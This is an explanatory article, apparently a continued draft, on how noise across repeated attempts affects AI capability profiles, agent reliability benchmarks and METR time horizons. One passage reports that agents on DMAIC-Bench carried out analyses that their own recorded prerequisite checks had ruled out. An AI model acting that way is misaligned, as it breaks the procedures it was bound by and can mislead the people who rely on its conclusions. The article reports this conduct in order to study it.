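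z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation.

They then limit z to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the limited z-values. It is zero if the model is equally far above or below people at everything, however strong or weak it is.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind illustrate the index with two benchmarks. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 15 problems, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples.

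| Model | AIME score (z) | ARC-AGI-1 score (z) | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (1.99) | 41% (−1.02) | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (2.29) | 75% (0.47) | 0.91 |

With two benchmarks, the index is half the gap between the z-values. The newer model is less jagged because it gained much more on the visual puzzles than on mathematics, where it had little room left to improve. Morris and colleagues present these figures only as an example of the method and don't endorse the two benchmarks as a profile of either model.

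The baseline has a large effect on the result. Morris and colleagues describe the AIME comparison as one with human experts. Average adults would probably solve very few of the problems, so a comparison with them could raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score to the limit of 3 and its index to about 2.0. Test ceilings also affect the index. A model with perfect scores on both tests would still have an index of 0.47, because its z-values would be 2.50 and 1.57.

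### Attempt noise in the index

The formula has no term for attempt noise, so chance differences between scores count as jaggedness. The number of problems solved in one run has a variance equal to the sum of p(1 − p) over the problems, where p is the probability of solving each one. For an expected score of 13.2 out of 15, the variance is largest when every problem has p = 0.88. It is then 15 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 1.58, which gives a standard deviation of 1.26 points, or 0.36 human standard deviations. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's two z-values is much larger, at about 3.

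The real noise was probably smaller. A single run gives a whole number of correct answers, so a score of 13.2 must be an average of some kind, and averaging reduces noise. Some problems are also probably harder for the model than others, which would reduce the noise further. If differences between attempts accounted for only a quarter of the variance, as for the median model on LeetCode, the standard deviation for one run would be about 0.18 human standard deviations.

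The puzzles also add noise. On a test of 100 puzzles, a score of 41% would have noise across attempts of at most 4.9 percentage points, or 0.22 human standard deviations. Together with the largest possible noise on AIME, this would give the index a standard deviation of about 0.21. The index squared is a variance, and attempts would account for at most about 2% of it, so almost none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's jaggedness on these two benchmarks can come from variation across attempts.

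Noise matters more when the true index is small. Chance differences can make a smooth profile look uneven, and because the index can't be negative, they raise its average. With the same amount of noise, a perfectly smooth model would get an index of about 0.17 on average.

Noise also has a larger effect on changes in the index between models. Morris and colleagues suggest tracking the index from one generation to the next, and calculate a fall of 0.60 from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. Under the same worst-case assumptions for both models, the noise in that change would be about 0.26. A fall of 0.60 would be unlikely to arise by chance, but a fall of 0.2 could be noise unless repeated runs showed otherwise.

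### Scores that count attempts differently

A profile built from published scores may also combine results that count attempts differently, such as pass@2 in one domain and pass@1 in another. As commonly reported, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 allow two answers per puzzle, while other benchmarks count a single attempt or take a majority vote over several.

If Gemini 2.5 Pro's 41% on ARC-AGI-1 is a pass@2 score, its pass@1 could be anywhere from 23%, if the model had the same chance on every puzzle, to 41%, if it always solved some puzzles and never solved the others. At 23%, the z-value would fall to −1.80 and the index would rise from 1.50 to 1.89. If we instead used pass@2 for both tests and assumed the same chance on every AIME problem, the index would be 1.73. Mixing pass@1 and pass@2 could therefore change the index more than the noise across attempts does. The human baseline also needs to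 account for the number of attempts, because people do better with a second try too.

Majority voting can widen the gap between domains. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each yes-or-no question correctly in one domain and a 30% chance in another, a majority vote over five independent attempts changes these chances to 84% and 16%. This widens the gap from 40 points to 67, whereas pass@5 would shrink it to 17.

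A result labeled "one run" can also involve several attempts. Potatmitis and colleagues point out that some reasoning strategies sample several chains of thought and vote among them within a single run. A profile should therefore state how many answers the system produced for each task, how it chose between them and how many the grader accepted.

### Comparisons between models

Attempts matter more when researchers compare two models on the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from having one set of questions rather than another. A paired comparison looks at the difference between two models' results on each question. For models A and B, its variance is

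Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is large when the same questions are hard for both models, and subtracting it removes much of the data noise. Subtracting it can't remove prediction noise, because the random variation in one model's answers to a question is independent of the other's.

In Zhou and colleagues' figures for GPT-4.1, variation across attempts accounted for 22% of the variance in single outcomes. If a second model had the same variances, and the two models' success probabilities had a correlation of 0.9 across problems, variation across attempts would account for about 74% of the variance in the difference between their results. Each model would be as consistent as before, but subtracting one model's results from the other's would cancel most of the variation between problems.

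Wang measured both kinds of noise on many benchmarks and found that prediction noise was usually larger in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise when he compared closely related versions of a model during training. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

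Averaging over several attempts therefore helps much more in a paired comparison than in estimating how one model would do on new questions. Wang estimates that the smallest difference between two models that an unpaired comparison of single runs can detect on HumanEval is about 11 percentage points. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Even rankings are unreliable without averaging across runs. In ReasonBENCH, OpenAI's o4-mini had a clearly higher average than Claude Haiku 4.5 on questions that require several documents, but it won only 88% of head-to-head comparisons between single runs. The best strategy beat its nearest competitor in 77% of such comparisons.

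Pairing doesn't reduce the noise when we compare one model's performance in two domains. The domains contain different questions, so there is no shared difficulty to subtract, and the data noise from both remains in the result. When we compare how jagged two models are, both can answer the same questions in each domain. Much of the data noise then cancels, and variance across attempts can become the main source of uncertainty.

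### Why differences are less reliable than scores

The same algebra limits what we can learn from profiles about differences between models. In test theory, a score's reliability is the share of its variance across test-takers that comes from real differences between them, and the rest is error. Subtracting one score from another can remove much of the real variance without removing any of the error variance.

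Suppose that many models take a mathematics test and a coding test, and that each score has a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.9. The error variance is then 0.1 in each score. Suppose also that the scores have a correlation of 0.8, because models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at coding. The difference between the scores has a total variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. Errors that are independent add up, so 0.2 of this is error and the reliability is only 0.5. In general, for two scores with equal variances,

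reliability of the difference = (average reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation).

High correlations between domains are common. Across the models in ReasonBENCH, the rank correlation between scores on the university science problems and the very hard exam questions was 0.94. If we treat this as an ordinary correlation, then even if each score had a reliability of 0.98, the difference between them would have a reliability of 0.67. Each test alone would rank the models very well, but a ranking by the difference between their scores would contain a good deal of error.

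The error in this calculation may come from variation across attempts, from the choice of questions or from both, depending on what a retest would change. If the retest used the same questions, only variation across attempts would add error, and researchers could make the difference between domains as reliable as they wanted by adding runs. If it used new questions, they would need more questions as well as more runs.

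The gap between the domains can be real even if the measured difference has low reliability. If every model scored about 40 points higher on one test than on the other, the average gap would be well established. The low reliability would affect only claims that the gap is larger for one model than for another.

### Domain averages and single anecdotes

Variance across attempts explains little of a large gap between domains when the scores are averages over a hundred or more tasks. GPT-4.1's average on the 99 LeetCode problems would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points from one run to the next, so this variance could hardly account for a gap of 20 or 30 points. It matters more on short tests. If two domains each had 15 problems, all with p = 0.5, the difference between their scores in a single run would have a standard deviation of 18 points, so a gap of 20 points could easily be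 chance.

People often judge AI systems by single examples, such as a chatbot that writes a working program and then miscounts the letters in a word. A single example is not averaged with others, so it is subject to the full variance across attempts. If p is the system's chance of success on a given task, the chance that a second attempt at a failed task would succeed is the average of p(1 − p) across tasks, divided by the overall failure rate.

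On the LeetCode problems, this chance differs greatly between models. After a failure by Qwen-Turbo, which passed 35% of its runs, a second attempt at the same problem would succeed only about 2% of the time. The figure is about 13% for GPT-4.1, which passed 60%, and about 34% for Gemini 3 Flash, which passed 81%. A single failure was therefore better evidence of a lasting weakness in Qwen-Turbo than in Gemini 3 Flash. On Milletarì and Kundu's business tasks, a second attempt would have succeeded after about 27% of failures before fine-tuning.

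The examples that people share are also a biased sample of attempts. If 10,000 people ask a question that a model answers correctly 99% of the time, about 100 of them will see it fail, and their conversations are the most likely to spread. The same bias can make a model look better at a hard task than at an easy one. Suppose that p is 0.95 for the easy task and 0.05 for the hard one. If 10,000 people each tried both tasks once, about 25 of them (0.25%) would see the model fail the easy task and pass the hard one.

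Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a model's measured profile with the one its users perceive. They say the two might differ because users find it hard to write good prompts, or because benchmarks don't represent real tasks well. Selecting striking examples could also make a model seem more jagged than its averages imply.

Repeating the attempt is an easy way to check an anecdote about a failure. If a model fails all ten attempts at the same prompt, its probability of success on that prompt, p, is below 26% with 95% confidence, so the failure was not a rare accident. Trying several wordings would then help to show whether the model has trouble with the task or only with the original wording.

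## Repeated runs of AI agents on the same tasks

Differences between attempts accounted for about a quarter of the variance in outcomes on the LeetCode problems, where each attempt was a single request. Agents take many steps, so their attempts have more chances to diverge. In 2026, three research groups reported on agents that repeated the same multi-step tasks three to twenty times.

### Five runs for each of 15 models

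In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. One benchmark was GAIA, whose 165 questions require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, from which they kept 26 of the 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted every task five times, with the temperature set to zero wherever the model allowed it.

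Their measure of outcome consistency starts from the share of runs that passed a given task, written p̂:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)².

With five runs, a task scores 1 if every run ends the same way, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. The score equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), so it measures how far the variance across attempts falls below its maximum of 0.25. Suppose two agents each pass 60% of their attempts. One always passes the same 60% of tasks and scores 1, while the other has a 60% chance of passing each task and scores 0.04 over many runs.

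With only five runs, chance makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has a true consistency of 0 but would score 0.2 on average. The formula also counts consistent failure as much as consistent success, so an agent that never succeeds scores 1. An agent with an average success rate of 10% or 90% can't score below 0.64, whereas an agent at 50% could score anything from 0 to 1.

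Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models, and the newest models were not reliably more consistent on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can approach a task in more ways. The difference may also arise partly because weaker models fail the same tasks every time, which is the explanation the researchers offer for models that were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions. Comparing small and large models with similar success rates would help separate the two explanations.

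From run to run, an agent tended to use the same kinds of action but in a different order. The amount of computation it used also varied considerably, especially on GAIA.

### A small gain over two years

The study's best-known finding is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability here is a composite score, and the consistency of outcomes makes up only a ninth of it. The composite gives equal weight to three components:

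- Consistency covers outcomes, the sequence of actions, and costs such as time and computation.
- Robustness compares accuracy under normal conditions with accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic action.

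The composite rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Most models already handled tool failures and changed formats well, so those scores had little room to rise, which limited the composite's rise. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and average success, improved noticeably, but on GAIA models got no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Outcome consistency, which concerns variance across attempts, also improved little.

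Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and that they ran each with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop. Other reasonable choices of metrics and weights would give different scores. They also warn that testing at a temperature of zero may overstate the reliability of agents that are most accurate at higher temperatures. Readers found a mistake in the outcome-consistency calculation in an earlier preprint, so figures quoted from that version may be out of date.

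### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately even for very capable models, because capability guarantees consistency only when accuracy is perfect. Current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic agent tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues expect researchers to keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until accuracy is perfect, two models with the same accuracy can still differ as the split and uniform domains did, and users can work around failures only if the failures occur on the same tasks each time.

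The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises, because the formula allows less inconsistency. At an average success rate of 95%, outcome consistency must be at least 0.81, and at 99% it must be at least 0.96. But even a small failure rate matters to someone who needs a long run of successes. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task would pass 20 attempts in a row only 82% of the time.

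Rabanser and colleagues also accept that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use.

The paper makes four recommendations. Evaluators should run each task several times and vary the wording and environment. Developers should optimise agents for reliability as well as capability. Organisations should set minimum scores that an agent must reach before deployment, as aviation regulators do for aircraft systems. Reliability requirements should be stricter for agents that act without human review. In the paper's example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

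### Twenty attempts at business tasks

Five runs can't distinguish a task an agent passes 90% of the time from one it always passes. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran each model 20 times on each of 507 tasks, or 10,140 attempts per model. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, covers online retail, travel booking, car insurance, internal IT support at an online bank, and IT and HR support at a consulting firm. As in τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated person and follows written policies. It passes only if it makes every required change to the records and no others. Thirty tasks also have requirements for the final message, such as including a disclosure.

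Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic, had the highest pass@1, at 66.5%, and a pass^20 of 47.5%. The gap between the two scores was much larger for Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a pass@1 of 57.4% and a pass^20 of 17.6%. It was slightly larger again for Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open-weight model from Alibaba, with a pass@1 of 51.7% and a pass^20 of 10.9%. Qwen3.8-27B's pass@20 was 89.4%, so it failed all 20 attempts on about 11% of tasks, passed all 20 on another 11%, and had mixed results on the remaining 78%.

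Li and colleagues publish the standard error of each model's pass@1 across tasks, which allows a wider comparison because it shows how much the observed success rates differ from task to task. Subtracting the part of this variation due to having only 20 attempts leaves the variance of p, which gives pass^2 by the relation described earlier. Pass@2 is then twice pass@1 minus pass^2. The table shows the resulting estimates for the seven models with the highest pass@1, excluding models that Li and colleagues trained themselves.

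| Model | pass^2 (estimate) | pass@1 | pass@2 (estimate) | Share of variance across attempts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 66.5% | 70% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | 65.4% | 75% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52% | 61.9% | 72% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 59.2% | 69% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55% | 58.3% | 62% | 15% |
| Kimi-K3 | 44% | 57.4% | 70% | 53% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 51.7% | 65% | 53% |

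The order of the models depends on the measure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is fifth on pass@1, third on pass^2 and last on pass@2. If it fails a task once, it will probably fail again, so a second attempt adds only about 4 points to its score, compared with 13 for Kimi-K3. Astra scores lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on pass@1 but is probably better at completing a task twice in a row. Claude Opus 5 leads on pass@1 and pass^2, but GPT-5.4 leads on pass@2, which requires only one success in two attempts. Some neighbouring models are too close to rank with confidence. For example, Li and colleagues consider the pass@1 scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 compatible within their error bars.

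As in τ-bench, some of the variation comes from the simulated person, whose wording differs between attempts. The language model that plays this person may also invent facts. Two AI judges checked 19,390 of its replies and flagged 6.3% as containing a contradiction or an unsupported claim that mattered to the task. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of the flagged replies. The rate of flagged replies ranged from 0.4% in conversations with one agent to 24% with another, so this noise may not affect all models equally.

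Li and colleagues also sorted the failed attempts by their main visible symptom. On average, 80% involved tool use, a category that includes failing to recover from an error message or an unsuccessful search. The share was highest for GPT-6 Astra (97%) and Claude Opus 5 (96%), the two models with the lowest variance across attempts in the table. This may be because they hit the same obstacle every time they attempt certain tasks, but the labels describe symptoms and don't establish causes.

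### Failures that recur on every attempt

Some failures hardly vary between runs. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 97 data-analysis tasks based on industrial quality control, with three attempts at each task. DMAIC is a standard method with five stages: define, measure, analyse, improve and control. Each stage has prerequisites. For example, a factory needs to know that its inspectors judge parts consistently before it relies on their reject counts.

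An agent must run these checks and act on the results. The evidence supports continuing in 48 tasks, stopping in 31 because a prerequisite has failed, and switching to a different analysis in 18. An attempt succeeds only if every scored decision is right.

Across the 13 agents, pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37% and pass^3 from 10% to 29%. The choice of measure changes how the agents rank, too. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, each solved 36 tasks at least once, more than any other agent, but solved only 21 and 19 of them, respectively, on all three attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved 32 at least once and 28 on all three.

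The contrast is sharper on the tasks where the agent should stop. Kimi-K3 solved 11 of these 31 tasks at least once but only 3 on every attempt. Astra solved 10 on all three attempts and never solved the other 21.

Nearly all the agents consistently failed the tasks that required a diversion, and retrying helps little with such failures. Eight of the 13 agents each failed all 54 attempts at the 18 tasks, so the average chance of success for each is below about 5.4%, with 95% confidence. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, solved four of the tasks at least once and two every time.

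Agents took the wrong route in 201 of the 272 decisions where they had correctly reported a check result that ruled out going on. In 174 of those 201 cases, the failed check came before the forbidden analysis in the agent's own record. In one task, inspectors still disagreed with the answer key after the factory rewrote its criteria. Astra noted that the new criteria had not made the inspections dependable, but analysed the reject counts anyway and labelled the results provisional.

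Peng and colleagues count a forbidden analysis as an error even if the agent's report doesn't rely on it. Experts reviewed 32 of these errors and found that 17 of the reports drew forbidden conclusions or recommended actions that the evidence ruled out. The other 15 withheld the invalid result or used an alternative that the experts accepted. In some of the repeated failures, the agent may therefore be consistently violating a procedure without reaching a wrong conclusion.

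Changing the instructions had a much larger effect than trying again. Peng and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment on 32 tasks, again with three attempts at each. When the instructions explained that stopping for a good reason counted as finishing the job, Astra's accuracy rose from 21% to 70% on decisions where it should stop or divert, but fell from 81% to 70% on decisions where it should continue. DeepSeek-v4-pro's accuracy on decisions where it should stop or divert stayed at 19% with the same explanation, but rose to 44% when the instructions stated the rule about prerequisites instead.

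These improvements made the agents less consistent. The share of tasks on which Astra's three attempts reached different verdicts rose from 4% to 12% when it had permission to stop, and DeepSeek's share rose from 14% to 23% with the rule. A fall in outcome consistency can reflect progress, because a system that always failed a task and now sometimes passes it is more capable but less consistent.

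### Bias and variance in errors

Pass/fail results don't show whether an agent repeats one mistake or makes a different one each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026) separates these cases by dividing a model's error into bias, the systematic part, and variance, the part that comes from differences between attempts. The paper calls the share of error due to variance "incoherence" and estimates it from at least 30 samples per question.

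On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias, so its incoherence is zero. If a model instead picks at random among the three wrong options, a third of its squared error is variance. Both models have a success probability of zero, so pass/fail results could not distinguish them, however many runs were made.

For a pass/fail outcome with success probability p, the squared error splits as

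1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is bias and the second is variance. Variance divided by the total error is p. Over many tasks, variance's share of the total error equals the chance that a second attempt succeeds after a failure, which was calculated earlier for the LeetCode problems. On Thinkingbox-Bench, the published standard errors imply that this chance is about 9% for GPT-6 Astra, 12% for Claude Opus 5, 28% for GPT-5.4 and 30% for Kimi-K3.

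Hägele and colleagues found that the share of error that comes from variance rises as models reason for longer or take more actions. Larger models tended to have a lower share than smaller ones on easy questions, but a higher share in several other settings. These results and those of Rabanser and colleagues suggest that making models larger won't by itself remove variance across attempts.

Thinkingbox-Bench allows a rough comparison of the effect of task length, since its booking tasks require 8.8 actions on average and its retail tasks 4.4. The estimated variance share of the error is slightly higher in booking than in retail for GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3, and slightly lower for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The two domains also differ in their policies, tools and difficulty, so this doesn't refute the finding, but it suggests that the number of actions alone doesn't reliably predict how much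 an agent's results will vary.

The share of error that comes from variance also differs from the amount of variance. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 10% chance on a hard one. Its variance is 0.25 on the easy question and 0.09 on the hard one, so its outcome consistency is higher on the hard question even though it does worse there. Greater difficulty can therefore raise or lower consistency. On GAIA, some models were more consistent on harder questions and others were less consistent.

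### Variation between models and kinds of task

No single figure describes how much agents vary between attempts. The table gives estimates for each domain in Thinkingbox-Bench, made with the same calculation from standard errors. Each estimate is the percentage of the variance in single outcomes that comes from differences between attempts at the same task.

| Domain | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi-K3 |
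|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 8% | 16% | 34% | 42% |
| Car insurance | 27% | 21% | 43% | 55% |
| Travel booking | 8% | 21% | 45% | 61% |
| Bank IT support | 16% | 17% | 57% | 64% |
| Consulting IT and HR | 15% | 17% | 37% | 53% |

These estimates are approximate because each domain has only about 100 tasks, but the differences between models are large. In every domain, Kimi-K3's share is at least twice that of Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. The kind of task also affects the models differently. Astra's results vary most in car insurance, while GPT-5.4's vary most in bank IT support.

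Two agents can have similar pass rates but different chances of succeeding on a second attempt. Claude Opus 5 passed 50% of its attempts at booking tasks, and Kimi-K3 passed 51% of its attempts at car insurance tasks. After a failure, a second attempt would succeed about 11% of the time for Claude Opus 5 and 28% of the time for Kimi-K3.

A second attempt also narrows the gap between best and worst domains more for some models than for others. Kimi-K3 does best in retail and worst in bank IT support, and the gap between them shrinks from 41 points on pass@1 to an estimated 32 on pass@2. Claude Opus 5 does best in retail and worst in booking, and its gap shrinks only from 31 points to 28. The difference between the two models' gaps therefore falls from 10 points to 4 when a second attempt is allowed.

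## Task length at different required success rates

The agent benchmarks in the previous section measure how often an agent passes a fixed set of tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead fixes a success rate, usually 50% or 80%, and estimates how long a task can be before the agent's success rate falls below it. This length, called the agent's time horizon, is the time a skilled person needs for the task. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

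### From repeated runs to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that simulates share trading by a factor of 30. The researchers timed contractors with relevant experience on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. They estimated the length of tasks for which they had no usable time. METR (2026) later enlarged the suite to about 230 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

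Each model attempts each task several times. An analysis by METR from March 2026 gives eight attempts as typical, while METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries its current results, now gives six. METR then fits a logistic curve to the success rates:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β), so the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon depends only on β. It is 4 when β is 1 and about 10 when β is 0.6.

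The 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. METR explains in a note on the method's limitations that two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the curve independently. A model that improves on tasks it rarely passes may get a lower 80% horizon, because the curve becomes flatter.

### Horizons at 50% and 80%

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
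| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early 2026) | at least 16 hours | just over 3 hours | 5 or more |

The first two rows use the original tasks, and the others use the enlarged suite. The 80% figure for Opus 4.6 follows from adjusted values that METR published in March. The 80% figure for Mythos Preview comes from Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives four hours instead, which would make the ratio at least 4.

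METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. To locate a 50% horizon, evaluators need enough tasks that the model usually fails, and the suite has no task longer than 30 hours. The uncertainty is large even below 16 hours. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

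In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's next round of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), crediting The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the 50% horizon is 4 to 10 times as long as the 80% horizon, the 80% horizon would be between 4 and 10 hours.

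### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the decline in success with length. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon, T, is its half-life:

success rate = 2^(−t/T).

If a model's 50% horizon is T, its success rate is 71% on a task half as long as T and 25% on one twice as long. For any model, the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times the 80% horizon, 6.6 times the 90% horizon and 69 times the 99% horizon.

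The ratios in the table are all larger than the 3.1 that the half-life model predicts. A reader's comment on the 2026 essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* lists ratios for other models, which are also all larger than 3.1. They range from 3.5 for GPT-3.5 to 10.6 for Opus 4.5, with GPT-5 at 5.2. Success rates therefore fall more gradually with task length than the half-life model predicts. Agents do worse on short tasks and better on long ones than it would predict from the same 50% horizon.

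Hamilton (2026) tested a more flexible model, the Weibull distribution, which statisticians use to study how long patients or machine parts last:

success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

The parameter λ sets the overall scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for METR's human contractors. These estimates persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

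The change matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. With k = 0.6, the 50% horizon is 6.6 times the 80% horizon and about 1,160 times the 99% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, the 99% horizon would be about 16 seconds, compared with more than four minutes under a constant failure rate. Both figures are calculated rather than measured. Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, but Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve.

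### Why success falls so gradually

Hamilton interprets the falling failure rate as a sign that agents recover from problems, so an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has got through the early part of a task. But the overall failure rate can also fall when the chance of failure stays constant within each task, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half the tasks (the easy group) and 20 minutes on the rest (the hard group). Within each group the failure rate is constant, so the 50% horizon is 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. When an evaluator pools the groups, the 80% horizon is about 14 minutes and the 50% horizon is about 73 minutes, or 5.2 times as long. The agent fails most hard tasks longer than 20 minutes, so its successes on much longer tasks come almost entirely from the easy group. Final pass/fail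 results can't distinguish this explanation from Hamilton's. To do that, evaluators would need to record when runs go wrong, or compare success on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

Some of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may come from errors in measuring task length. METR's March analysis estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. These errors put results at the wrong place on the length scale, which flattens the fitted curve. The flatter curve lowers the 80% horizon and, for the strongest models, raises the 50% horizon.

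A few failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. They strongly affect the fit because the logistic formula makes success on such tasks almost certain. To measure this effect, METR altered the results for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from twelve hours to nine.

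The fitting procedure also affected the ratio. METR first gave Opus 4.6 horizons of 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of 14. Correcting a mistake in the fit reduced this to 10. When METR tried to allow for errors in task lengths, the ratio fell further, to between 5 and 6 for four different curves. These corrections are very uncertain, but they suggest that measurement problems produced much of the unusually large ratio. The ratio stays above 3.1 even after them, so differences between tasks or recovery during them probably still contribute.

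### A coin toss or a different set of tasks

With a 50% horizon of two hours, a model's results on two-hour tasks could resemble either the uniform domain or the split domain described earlier. METR says actual results fall between the two. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

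If tasks in the first two groups would give the same result on every further attempt, only the mixed tasks contribute variance across attempts, and they could account for at most a third of the total variance. If the mixed tasks' success probabilities were also spread evenly between 0 and 1, that share would be 22%, close to the quarter that Zhou and colleagues found for the median model on LeetCode problems. A second attempt after a failure would then succeed about 11% of the time, compared with half the time if every task were a coin toss. The true share of variance across attempts may be somewhat higher, because a task whose outcome varies can still give the same result every time in a small number of runs.

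METR's results for individual tasks show similar differences at longer task lengths. The enlarged suite includes five machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. Opus 4.5 passed them on 0%, 25%, 25%, 50% and 100% of attempts. By the earlier formula, about half of the variance comes from differences between tasks and half from variation between attempts at the same task, though five tasks allow only a rough estimate. On the four tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always pass, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% of attempts.

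Those four results had a large effect on the newer model's horizon. When METR removed all the publicly available tasks, including the RE-Bench ones, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Small groups of tasks could also distort results on the original suite. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the suite had only six tasks between two and four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed none of them. A sudden drop in success at one task length may therefore show a weakness in one subject.

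Horizons differ more across domains than across success rates. METR's limitations note reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but those for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens the horizons in the table by a factor of about 4 to 11. If the curves for two domains are equally steep, this divides both horizons by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. A capability profile measured in task lengths would then be just as uneven at 80% as at 50%, unlike the profiles of success rates that pass@k flattened and pass^k steepened.

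### How long the 80% horizon lags behind

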